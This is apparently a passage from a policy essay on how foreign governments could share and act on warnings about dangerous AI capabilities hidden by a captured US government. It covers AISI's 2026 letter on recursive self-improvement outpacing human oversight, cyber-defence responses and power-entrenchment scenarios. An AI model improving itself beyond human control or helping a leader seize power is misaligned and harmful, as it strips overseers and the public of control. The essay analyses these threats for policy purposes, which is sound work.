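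The argument for coordination is particularly strong for notices because different institutions have different abilities. AISI has the best testers but can't compel a developer to answer it, while the AI Office has the legal powers to do so but less testing experience. If both received the same alert, AISI could judge whether the results were plausible while the AI Office demanded documents. Smaller countries could also get expert help. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's help to other countries.

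The group could also discourage retaliation by agreeing to go public together. For example, if five governments had received a notice and Washington threatened one of them, all five could publish the bare alert on the same day. A president might be willing to cut off Norway's access to American models, but he would be much more reluctant to cut off Norway, Canada, Australia and the whole EU, because customers there provide a good share of American developers' revenue.

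A large group may include unreliable members. The Emirates and Singapore could be among the first to give way to American pressure because they buy advanced American chips. An undemocratic member might also want a powerful hacking model for its own purposes. A smaller group of governments that already share sensitive information could receive the notices, with the wider group ready to support those governments publicly.

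### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter warning about where AI was heading, and it appeared on the government's website the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said they believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could soon grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

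Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. The letter, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, said the prospect of this happening without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also said that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

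According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. By August, Claude models were doing most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

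These numbers show how much work the companies have handed to AI, but they are a weaker guide to how much faster research is going. An agent can spend six working days on experiments that prove useless. The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own estimates. They also said that progress could slow if computing power and training data run short, or if models struggle to interpret ambiguous results. Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

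The letter is a good example of a foreign institute warning the public about mostly American technology. It quickly reached American readers when WSOC-TV, a local North Carolina station, carried the Associated Press's report. There is no sign that anyone in Washington approved the letter or tried to stop it.

But AISI published the letter at Burnham's request, and he wanted support for an international agreement on AI that he hopes to reach at the 2027 G20 summit. The letter described a general trend and revealed no company's secrets. A warning that an American leader had taken over a particular model would be far more awkward for a British prime minister, who might well ask AISI to keep it private.

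The directors also pointed out that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and independent researchers could therefore learn about these models late. AISI plans to propose industry standards for monitoring advanced models and being open about automated research, but these will be voluntary.

### Better defences abroad

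There is fairly good evidence that governments take defensive action after a warning. In April 2026, AISI reported that a preview of Mythos had completed the institute's simulated network attack. Two British ministers then wrote to business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), explained that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the letter told boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority.

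Governments can also act within hours. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The shutdowns probably prevented some attacks, though nobody has published an estimate of how many.

Later measures were slower and more expensive. The October budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disrupted their main one, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

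It is harder to show that all this has made Britain safer. In November an attack that seems to have used AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Britain also recorded more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The attackers may have improved faster than the defenders, or the defences may have stopped many attacks that nobody counted. A notice would at least let governments start repairing their networks earlier, and they could do so without confronting the captured government or telling anyone why.

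### Informing the home country's public and courts

A foreign government could also tell the American public about dangerous capabilities that the captured U.S. government had concealed. This is plausible because American newspapers could report a British statement, for example, and the First Amendment would make it hard for the U.S. government to stop them. But the British government would have to be willing to publish what it knew, since a notice it kept confidential wouldn't help American voters.

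It is unclear how much the public would care. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that safety laws became more likely in the United States after big Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI. It doesn't list AISI's letter as a cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the same day for the US government to have the power to halt dangerous development, but his essay and the letter were responses to many of the same events. A captured government's supporters might also dismiss a foreign warning as interference.

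Courts are an even weaker route. A judge can't act on a British press release alone, because someone who has been harmed has to bring a case and produce evidence. The US government could refuse to hand over documents under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The developer's original notice and its cryptographic commitment would help a plaintiff show that officials had known about the model. No one has brought such a case based on an AI warning, and one could easily take longer than a captured government would need to carry out its plans.

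### Restraining a captured government

No case shows a foreign government restraining a captured one after an AI warning. The White House reversed its policy on British testing in October after Narayan lobbied for a change, but that was a disagreement between allies about access. A leader who needed a secret capability to stay in power would have much stronger reasons to ignore British ministers.

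Older examples are only partly encouraging. Exposure changed the Chinese government's behaviour over SARS, but its leaders could admit the problem without losing power. Leaders using an AI model to entrench themselves might respond to exposure by moving faster.

Foreign governments have some means of pressure. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from supplying and servicing machines used to make chips for American developers, it could eventually slow those developers' work. But this would not affect the chips already in American data centres, which are all a captured government would need to keep using the model. Sanctions and suspending military cooperation would also take time and hurt the countries that imposed them.

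A warning might work better by helping people inside the home country. Forethought points out that a leader who seizes military communications can convince opponents that they have already lost. If an ally that shares some of those networks had been alerted, its officers could warn their American counterparts to repair the systems and keep a backup way to contact each other. Soldiers who could still talk to each other would find it easier to refuse an unlawful order. This would require trusted contacts and enough time to reach them, and the leader might already have replaced the officers who would listen.
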